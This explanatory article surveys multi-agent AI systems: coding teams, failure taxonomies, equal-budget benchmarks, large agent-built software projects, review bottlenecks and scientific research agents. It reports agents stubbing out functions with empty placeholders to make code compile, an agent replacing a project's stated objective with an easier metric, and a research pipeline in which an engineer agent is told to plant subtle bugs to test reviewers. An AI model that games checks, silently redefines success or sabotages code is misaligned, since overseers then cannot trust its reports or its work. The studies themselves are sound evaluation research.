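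In one of them, a second agent reviews Devin's code before a person sees it. It finds two bugs per change request on average, and about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer works best when it has not seen the coding agent's history. This departs from Yan's 2025 advice to share as much as possible. The reviewer avoids the clutter of a long history, and because it hasn't read the user's instructions, it can question a bad one. Devin, which has read them, decides which of the reviewer's findings to act on.

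Yan also argues that two copies of the same model share less bias than one person doing both jobs would. His bug counts are weak evidence for this because they omit the bugs that both copies missed. GPT-5 often failed every attempt at the same task when METR ran it repeatedly, which is a reason to doubt his claim.

Another arrangement lets a fast, cheap model consult a stronger one. Results were disappointing with Cognition's own model SWE-1.5, which was poor at detecting when it needed help, but performance improved when Claude and GPT models consulted each other. A manager Devin can also divide a large job among child Devins. Managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and to write as if the children had the same context they did. Cognition had to work on each problem separately. Yan still considered unstructured swarms "mostly a distraction",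 despite Cognition's later enthusiasm for them.

Anthropic has also used many agents in parallel to build a C compiler of about 100,000 lines, and in 2026 it ran experiments with groups of Claude agents. Yan's reservation is that such projects have a simple, checkable measure of success, which most real software lacks.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Anthropic and Cognition describe faults in their own products. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is an attempt to list the faults of multi-agent systems in general. Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed it from about 150 records of runs, then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT, which imitates the roles in a software company. Three people independently labelled 15 records to check that the categories were clear. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88,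 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Group | Failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | A research agent keeps searching after it has enough results |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against its own stated reasoning | A subagent guesses which chip shortage the lead agent means |
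| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly | A later agent accepts an earlier agent's evidence without examining it |

A single agent can also repeat steps, drift off the task or stop too early, so the list of team failures alone doesn't show whether one agent would have done better.

The MAST runs used models that are now old, but several of the same failures recur in newer work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines teams of agents estimating probabilities for a series of markets. In one pipeline, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another team, agents that criticised one another's views abandoned a correct minority opinion. Both failures fit MAST categories, but a third, in which the agents settled near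 a midpoint, did not fit any single category well.

How a team shares information also affects which failures are possible. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that hold private information and may work for different people. These agents have no shared conversation history to lose, but failing to ask for clarification is a more serious problem for them. New failures also appear, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability.

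*MAESTRO* (2026) finds that different models tend to fail in different ways, so the proportions in MAST's data probably do not describe current systems. Faulty runs often finish without an error message, and language models judging the same run can disagree about the cause. This is a reason to trust MAST's categories more than the labels, since a model assigned the labels for most of MAST's records.

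### One agent against a team on the same budget

The comparison missing from Anthropic's post is one between a team and a single agent with equal resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, attempted it with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They kept the tools and instructions the same and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

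- Independent agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Debating agents exchange messages over several rounds and try to reach a consensus.
- An orchestrator checks what its subagents return before combining it.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its subagents can also message one another.

The results depended heavily on the task. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

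| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | about 0% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |

An orchestrator raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. Agents that debated each other did 9% better on web research and 6% better on office tasks. But averaged over all tasks and teams, performance fell by 0.3%.

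Records of individual runs show why the extremes are so far apart. On a financial question about a merger, one subagent could follow the regulatory news while another read the company's filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent worked through the same sources in sequence and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent built a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

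The bug-fixing results are consistent with Yan's warning about code, but each combination of model and team attempted only 20 bugs, so each result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

The budgets may also have been less equal than Kim and colleagues intended. Overall, orchestrated teams succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so they seem to have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, and their lack of an average advantage is stronger evidence against them.

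### How much a team amplifies errors

Kim and colleagues also calculated an error amplification factor for each arrangement, with a single agent set at 1. It was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating agents, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator.

These numbers estimate the extra work that errors cause during a run, so they don't mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall success rates give a similar ratio of 1.2 for independent agents, which failed 63% of the time against 53% for a single agent. The ratio for the other three arrangements is close to 1.

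Even the larger factors are hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues define them by the harm coordination failures cause, but independent agents, which never communicate, have the highest factor and no recorded coordination failures. The factor was also not a significant predictor of performance once the analysis accounted for other features of the team.

Their counts of particular errors are easier to use. An orchestrator reduced the rate of overlooking an established fact from a baseline of 16–25% to 8.3%, while independent agents stayed at 24.1%. More communication did not always help. Coordination failures rose from 1.8% with an orchestrator to 12.4% in hybrid teams, where messages and shared information could go wrong in more channels.

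### A saboteur in the pipeline

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment that isolates the value of checking. In a fixed pipeline, agents playing a product manager, an architect and a project manager prepared the work for an engineer agent. The researchers told the engineer to insert subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, and did not tell the other agents. A quality-assurance agent reviewed the code at the end but could not change it.

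The pipeline wrote solutions to 164 short Python problems. With the largest version of the open model Qwen 3.5 (27 billion parameters), sabotage cut the success rate from 97.6% to 43.9%. Sabotage did not lower the smallest version's success rate, because that model solved few problems and was too weak to sabotage the code competently. Adding a final agent that could fix the code after the review reduced the large model's drop from 53.7 points to 0.6.

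The fixer agent helped much less with ordinary mistakes, so the repair rate in the compounding arithmetic was high for planted errors but low for the model's own. Without sabotage, the large model failed four of the 164 problems whether or not the fixer was present. A 9-billion-parameter version failed 14 without the fixer and 12 with it. All the agents in a pipeline ran on the same model, so the fixer could correct bugs in solutions to problems the model knew how to solve, but it helped little with the rest.

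The experiment tested a single saboteur with fixed instructions, on short problems and with models far smaller than the leading ones. A saboteur that adapted to the reviewer would be harder to catch, as would a bug spread across a large repository or a malicious architect whose plan the later agents trusted. The results do show that a pipeline is not inherently fragile, since the design that failed had a reviewer whose report no agent could act on.

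### When a team wins on an equal budget

A team of agents is most likely to succeed when the work divides into parts that each agent can do without knowing the others' decisions. Financial analysis met this condition and Minecraft planning did not, although Kim and colleagues rated the two about equally complex. Reading is usually easier to divide among agents than writing. When the parts have to fit together closely, having one agent do all the writing avoids most of the conflicts Yan describes.

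A team also helps only when a single agent fails often enough. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because coordination takes as much effort as before while there is less left to gain. This rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on bug fixing and command-line tasks. But on office tasks, debating agents improved on a single agent's 62.9% success rate, and the statistical effect behind the rule becomes uncertain once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The 45% threshold is therefore better treated as a rough guide.

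The single agent's success rate also changes as models improve. Kim and colleagues' strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025. They report that the relative merits of the arrangements were the same for frontier models outside their main analysis. But a newer model may succeed often enough alone on a task where a team helped in 2025, and teams would then help on harder tasks instead.

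A small team is better when the budget is fixed. In Kim and colleagues' data, doubling the number of agents roughly tripled the number of turns, and beyond three or four agents, each agent had too little of the budget left for its own reasoning. The best number varied by model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a similar pattern in more recent work on web applications, where token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. But total token use continued to rise, and low token use per agent doesn't establish that eight agents do better work than one.

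At least one agent in the team must be able to check and correct results before they reach the final answer. This can be either an orchestrator or a reviewer whose findings go back to the writer. Kim and colleagues found no general advantage from mixing models, although a different model might catch errors that a second copy of the same model would repeat. On web research, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model. Yan's better results with Claude and GPT came from pairing two strong models and choosing between them by task.

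The size of the job also matters, and the equal-budget evidence is weakest on this point. Kim and colleagues' runs averaged 4,800 tokens, while Anthropic's lead agent has a context window of 200,000 tokens. Their experiment barely tests Anthropic's main reason for using a team, that some research is too large to fit in one agent's context window. On such a job, a single agent has to discard or condense much of what it reads. A few subagents reading separate material could then do better with the same number of tokens, if their reports keep the details the lead agent needs.

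## Building a compiler, a browser and a runtime with many coding agents

In the first half of 2026, developers at Cursor and Anthropic had groups of agents work on programs that would normally take a team months or years. These projects were far larger than the benchmark tasks on which Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a web browser that Cursor's agents wrote in January. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* covers a compiler, which turns C source code into processor instructions. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) explains how agents translated Bun, a runtime that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust.

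| | Browser | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | Hundreds | 16 | About 64 |
| Duration | Almost a week | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Code | Over 1 million lines | About 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines added |
| Main test of correctness | None reported | Public test suites and an existing compiler | Bun's existing test suite |
| Cost | Not given in dollars | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |

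The builders reported these figures themselves. Cursor sells coding agents, Carlini works at Anthropic, and so does Sumner, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. None of them gave a single agent the same job and budget, so the projects show that a group of agents can do such work, but not that it does the work better than one agent would.

### Cursor's browser

Cursor began with agents of equal rank. Each one read a shared file listing what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but some agents updated the file without taking it. Agents also held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. Cursor then dropped the lock and rejected any update based on an outdated copy of the file. This was more robust, but agents still made small, safe changes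 and avoided the hard problems.

A hierarchy worked better. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, sometimes starting sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker agent finished one task and added the result to the shared code without consulting other workers. After each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh to keep the agents from straying from the goal. Cursor also tried an integrator agent to control quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it held up the workers, which could already resolve conflicts themselves.

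People designed this arrangement and experimented extensively with the agents' instructions. As evidence, Lin offers a screenshot and the public source code, but he does not report how many web pages the browser displays correctly. A browser can contain a million lines of code and still fail on most websites. The number of agents is also unclear. The software developer Simon Willison refers to thousands of parallel agents in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), while Lin wrote of hundreds in his own post.

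In another Cursor experiment, agents moved the company's product from one interface framework to another. Over three weeks, they added 266,000 lines of code and removed 193,000. The result passed the automated checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

### Carlini's compiler

Carlini ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own copy of the repository, and used no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after it to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git rejected the later claim, and that agent had to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own and deleted its claim. Edits often conflicted, but the agents could usually reconcile them. Some agents had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

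Claims of this kind had failed at Cursor, probably because an agent that forgot to release one blocked the file that every agent needed, rather than only one task as in Carlini's system.

Carlini spent most of his effort on tests. While hundreds of small tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that was a single huge test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

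Carlini divided the job by using GCC, a well-established C compiler, as a reference. A program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the program switched some of the new compiler's files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. Different agents could then look for different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, so Carlini also needed a way to find such pairs.

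The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, but it still can't replace GCC. Its output runs more slowly than code compiled by GCC with all optimisation switched off. It calls GCC to compile the code for one start-up phase on x86 processors, because its own version takes up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last steps of building a program, were still buggy. New features and fixes often broke existing features even after Carlini added stricter automated checks, and he thought the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

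The "Almost" in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate, since a person chose the goal, built the tests and stepped in when all the agents were stuck. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code. He was generally impressed, according to Willison, and argued that design and stewardship become more important as agents take over implementation.

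### The Bun port

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Zig programmers have to free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He then tried the process on three files.

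When Sumner extended it to every file, the agents were interfering with each other's work within about two minutes. One ran a Git command that set aside unsaved changes in the shared copy, another restored them, and a third command discarded unsaved work. The repository was too large to give every agent its own copy, so he banned all such commands and split the agents into four groups of 16, each sharing one copy.

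The port used about 50 workflows, programs that hand tasks to agents in a loop. In each round, one agent wrote code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to find out why the code was wrong. In one case they found that Bun would free a piece of memory while another library was still using it, then free it a second time. That code had compiled without an error. Cognition had also found that a reviewer works best without the coding agent's history.

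The translated code initially produced about 16,000 compiler errors by Sumner's count, though The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives about 1,600. In a workflow with instructions to get the code to compile, the agents replaced some failing functions with empty placeholders that compiled but did nothing. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped adding placeholders within a few hours.

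Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without changes. They contain more than a million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor and he had confirmed that none was skipped. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

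For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the workflows and read their output. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of fixing the code by hand. He also compared much of the Rust code with the original, but one person could not have read a million lines closely in that time.

### What a test suite contributes

The compiler and Bun projects each had a reference for correct behavior before the agents started. GCC could produce correct output for any file, and the old version of Bun defined how the new one should behave. Having such a reference lets agents work for days without a person judging each step. It also divides the work, because each failing test is a separate job. In the compounding arithmetic, a good test suite raises c, the share of errors that agents catch and repair.

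It raises c only for errors that the tests cover. The Bun port passed every test but introduced 19 known regressions, faults in things that had worked before. In one, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects reached. In another, a line that updated the development server ran in test builds but was missing from the released version, because two commands that look alike in Zig and Rust behave differently. Sumner's team has fixed all 19, and the port also fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig version.

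Most new software has no earlier version to compare it with, so someone must decide what counts as correct. Agents that make this decision themselves may settle for something easier than the user wanted.

### TheBotCompany

*TheBotCompany* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running software projects over several days, and includes an experiment in which agents set their own target. The user specifies what to build and how to tell whether it has succeeded, and three permanent manager agents do the rest. Athena plans the next milestone, Ares gets it built, and Apollo checks the result. Each manager can hire worker agents for particular roles, change their instructions and dismiss them. The system stores each worker's role and recorded lessons in files, so they persist between sessions.

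If Apollo rejects a milestone, Ares gets another attempt with half the previous budget of work cycles. This repeats until the milestone passes or the budget runs out, then Athena plans again. Workers run one at a time, which avoids the collisions Carlini and Sumner had to deal with but is slower than running them in parallel.

Lyu and colleagues ran four projects without human help after the initial two answers. Together they took 142 hours and cost about $1,500.

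| Project | Milestones | Hours | Cost | Share of checks Apollo rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of Apple's M2 processor | 12 | 49.1 | $527 | 5.3% |
| Database engine | 4 | 2.6 | $33 | 0% |
| LaTeX typesetting program | 95 | 62.9 | $700 | 18.6% |
| Python interpreter | 53 | 27.8 | $261 | 0% |

Apollo never rejected anything in the two projects with exact automated tests, because Ares could run the same tests before claiming to have finished. Apollo was more useful where quality was a matter of degree.

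The typesetting program was supposed to produce PDF files bit-for-bit identical to those of existing software. Athena concluded that this was unachievable and instead measured how similar the pages were pixel by pixel. It declared the project complete at an average similarity of 99.21%. The substitute was sensible, and a person might have chosen it too. But when Lyu and colleagues report that every project reached its main objective, they include this one, whose objective an agent had replaced.

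In the same project, a faulty change to section headings passed Apollo's tests of individual components, but a wider comparison showed that similarity had fallen from 97.88% to 97.51%. Athena ordered the change undone. Three milestones later, Athena tried nearly the same change with a different line height, and this time Apollo rejected it.

Lyu and colleagues also compared TheBotCompany with a single Claude Code agent on the five hardest problems of a programming benchmark, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both. TheBotCompany averaged 53.2 out of 80 for working code, against 43.6 for the single agent. They attribute the difference to coordination, but it comes entirely from one problem, on which TheBotCompany scored 48 and the single agent scored zero. Their averages on the other four were the same. The team also used 1.65 times as many tokens per attempt on average, and each result comes from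 a single run. The comparison is weak evidence for teams in general, but it is consistent with the narrower conclusion that separate planning and checking can help with a job on which a single session makes no progress.

### More code than people can review

The three large projects each had an expert builder who could give them full attention for days or weeks. In an ordinary company, the same reviewers have to keep up with everyone's agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests (GitHub's name for change requests) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

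The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools. They accounted for company-wide trends by comparing with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase at the level of AI use reached by April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

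The effect on reviewers is clearer. Each had about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the company's total grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

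Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without any comment, both before and after. A reviewer can read the code carefully and still leave no comment, but a reviewer with twice the workload has less time to read carefully.

Studies of open-source projects have mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by a person together with AI were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests are merged faster than people's, but that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments than people's did. More comments don't necessarily mean more human attention, since review bots wrote about half of the comments at the company He and colleagues examined.

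### From code to released software

Reviewing is only one of the steps between writing code and having people use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain in writing code remains after those steps. The study combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use, and compared changes in the output of developers who adopted AI with those of similar developers. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 40% with autocomplete tools, a cumulative 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

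Much less reached users. MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, summarises the result as 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Somewhat more new apps appeared in four marketplaces, but total app use did not rise. The gap is even wider when measured in lines of code. IT Brew reports that agents working interactively with a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

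Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI work is a poor replacement for missing human work. To see what that implies, suppose that output Y depends equally on AI work A and human work H, with both starting at 1:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If A rises by 180% and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, so the closeness of these figures to the observed 30% is weak evidence for the formula, but the formula explains why adding more coding agents would achieve little. A company could gain more by making testing or review faster, though if it does that by reading less carefully, some of the gain comes from reducing safety.

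### Have the faults increased?

The best evidence against these worries also comes from He and colleagues. At the company they studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly as human review declined. That share should have risen if lighter review had let through much more broken code. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

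This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence about faults that take months to appear or that nobody traces to a particular change. Reversals per developer still rose 1.4-fold, more slowly than pull requests but enough to add work. The merge rate is also a weaker signal than it was, because automated review has changed what a merge requires. These measures could easily miss a fault like Bun's filename limit, which caused no trouble until a large enough project reached it and was later corrected without reversing the port.

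### Code that nobody understands

Code review also teaches people how a program works, so when they stop reading the code, faults that reach users become harder to diagnose and repair. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well and were worse at debugging than those who learned without AI, and were not significantly faster on average.

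How much understanding people lose depends on the kind of job. The Bun port deliberately kept the structure of the Zig code, and Sumner argues that anyone who understood the old version can understand the new one. Cursor's browser had no earlier human-written version. Lin reports that newly started agents could still navigate its code, which helps if agents maintain it but does not mean that any person understands it.

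Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select important pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If the team can't explain a part, it would have to stop developing that part and hold back any release that depends on it until the team can explain it. This would measure understanding directly, unlike counts of reviews and approvals. But it would slow the work down, and auditing a sample is better at revealing that a team has lost track of its code than at finding a particular bug.

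### Other people's software

A program's supply chain is the set of outside components it relies on, and a fault in one component can affect every product that includes it. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. Claude Code has run on the Rust port of Bun since a version released on 17 June, about a month after the merge. In July, Willison inspected his installation of Claude Code and found that it contained Bun 1.4.0, while the latest regular public release was still 1.3.14. By then the port was running on what Willison describes as millions of devices, and most of their owners had presumably never heard of Bun.

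So far this has gone well. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed any other difference. His team has also completed 11 rounds of security review and set up continuous testing with unusual inputs, and people review the resulting fixes. But Claude wrote the code, reviewed it before the merge and carried out the security reviews, so a weakness that Claude models tend to overlook could have survived every stage. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot guarantee that memory is handled correctly.

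Companies that build on such a component can test it themselves. Before Prisma launched a hosting service on the new Bun, it tested the port for the memory leaks and connection failures it had encountered with the old version. Most Claude Code users had no chance to test the new runtime first, because it arrived in a routine update.

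## Teams of agents that do scientific research

The agents that wrote a compiler and ported Bun could check their work against tests. A scientific hypothesis can't be checked until someone runs an experiment, which can take months. Most developers of research agents therefore have the agents criticise one another's ideas before a scientist spends time on them. The best-documented example is Google's Co-Scientist, which was called the AI co-scientist when it appeared in February 2025. It is meant to propose new ideas, unlike Anthropic's Research feature, which gathers what others have written.

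### Co-Scientist and its tournament

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a team of agents that all run on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. A scientist writes a research goal, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a type of leukaemia. An orchestrator, the Supervisor, turns the goal into a queue of tasks and shares out computing time among six kinds of agent:

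- Generation agents search the literature and write hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts.
- Reflection agents act as peer reviewers. They discard obviously flawed ideas, search for earlier work, and break a hypothesis into assumptions that they check one by one.
- Ranking agents run a tournament between hypotheses.
- Proximity agents group similar hypotheses, which helps to remove duplicates and match close rivals.
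- Evolution agents write new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or repairing the leading ones.
- Meta-review agents look for criticisms that keep recurring and add them to every agent's instructions for the next round.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1200 points. A Ranking agent compares two hypotheses and picks a winner, which gains points while the other loses them. In the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)), so a 200-point lead means winning 76% of the time. The agent compares leading hypotheses in debates of several turns and weaker ones in a single quick comparison. A revised hypothesis competes alongside the original and has to win its own matches, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.

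Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's best hypotheses kept rising as the system used more computing time. The rise is weaker evidence of better hypotheses than it appears, because a model decides every match behind the ratings. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, objects that debates, tournaments and reviewer agents all amount to one model grading another. Gottweis and colleagues also acknowledge that the rating is not based on any independent ground truth.

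Their tests of individual agents suggest how much this matters. On a set of problems with known answers, the Reflection agent's reviews would favour a correct solution over an incorrect one only about 60% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.597), compared with 50% for guessing. The agent judged novelty better with a search tool. It rated already published ideas 6.14 out of 10 for novelty without the tool and 2.38 with it.

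Human experts also compared Co-Scientist with three single models on 11 research goals, without knowing which system had written what. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). But a system ranked at random would average 2.5, so the experts preferred Co-Scientist only slightly.

### What happened in the laboratory

Experiments are better evidence than either kind of ranking. Google's researchers and their collaborators arranged experiments on three problems, starting with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer.

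| Problem | Laboratory work | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs with some earlier evidence | Google and collaborators | 5 drugs | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | Google and collaborators | 3 drugs | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia drug combinations | Google and collaborators | 7 combinations in 2 cell lines | 2 worked better together than separately in both lines |
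| Liver scarring | Stanford University | Drugs for 3 biological targets | 2 reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |
| Gene transfer between bacteria | Imperial College London | 1 explanation | Matched an unpublished finding |

Among the drugs with no earlier evidence, only KIRA6 succeeded. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while the same effect on non-cancerous control cells took 180, a promising 18-fold gap. But halving the growth of two other leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to work on them would harm the control cells first. Another of the drugs, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit in a trial on heavily treated leukaemia patients. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which can't be tested on cells in a dish.

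People also did much of the choosing. Oncologists picked the first five drugs from Co-Scientist's top 30, so they deserve part of the credit for the three successes out of five. Measuring Co-Scientist's contribution would require comparing these drugs with ones that oncologists chose without it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) limits the justified claim to saying that, with expert guidance, the system generated candidates that were then supported by tests in laboratory cells. That limit seems right, and positive results in cells are still a long way from a treatment.

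In the most striking case, researchers at Imperial had worked out how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance, spread among so many bacterial species. The DNA uses tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Before publishing this, the group put the question to Co-Scientist, which ranked the same explanation first after two days. However, the researchers already knew that the question had a good answer, and choosing such a question is a large part of research. One match is also weak evidence of how often the top-ranked explanation is correct.

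### The Virtual Lab

The Virtual Lab, built by Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub in San Francisco, organizes the work of AI agents into meetings. A person sets up a principal investigator agent, which recruits specialist agents such as an immunologist and a machine-learning expert. A critic agent looks for mistakes. The preprint *The Virtual Lab* distinguishes team meetings, in which all the agents discuss an agenda, from individual meetings, in which one agent carries out a task.

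The team's job was to design nanobodies, small proteins that work like antibodies, against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents chose to modify four known nanobodies instead of starting from scratch. They then combined three existing programs. One scored how plausible a mutation was, another predicted how the mutated protein would fit against the virus, and the third estimated how strongly it would bind. A weighted score from all three was used to select 92 designs.

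John Pak's laboratory at the Biohub tested the nanobody designs. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that bacteria could produce more than 90% of the designs as soluble proteins, so the mutations had rarely ruined the structure. Of the two designs that gained new binding, one bound to the JN.1 and KP.3 variants while still binding strongly to the original virus, and the other bound to JN.1. Nobody had yet shown that these two nanobodies stop the virus from infecting cells, or that they are safe.

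The laboratory could afford to test all 92 designs, so two successes were enough. Such a low success rate would be a bigger problem if each hypothesis took a clinical trial to test.

According to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly*, people contributed only about 1% of the words in the meetings. Their role was larger than that, because they chose the problem, guided the agents at key moments and ran the experiments. Kim, Kwon and colleagues add that the quality of the output depends heavily on how people word the agendas.

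The choice of roles mattered too. Groups of generic agents repeated the same arguments and often failed to settle on a useful plan, while the critic caught errors in code and reasoning. But one researcher complained in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* that the agents were "too agreeable with each other". *TianJi* (2026) describes a later system for meteorology in which each agent proposes a hypothesis before any debate begins. This may help, because different ideas can at least appear before the agents start to agree.

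### Kosmos and the growth of error

Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific released in late 2025, works for much longer and analyses data itself. A scientist gives it a research objective and a dataset. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks in parallel, some searching the literature and others writing and running code. It then adds summaries of the results to a shared record called the world model, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. This lets about 200 agent runs build on one another without any agent reading everything. After up to 12 hours, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

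Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run, according to Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025). Seven research groups estimated that the findings of a full run would have taken them about six months. A simpler estimate, based on counting papers and analyses, was about four months. Neither estimate includes the time needed to check which findings are right.

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to reproduce each one or look for support in the literature. The scientists did not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The statement counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

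| Kind of statement | Statements | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 82.1% |
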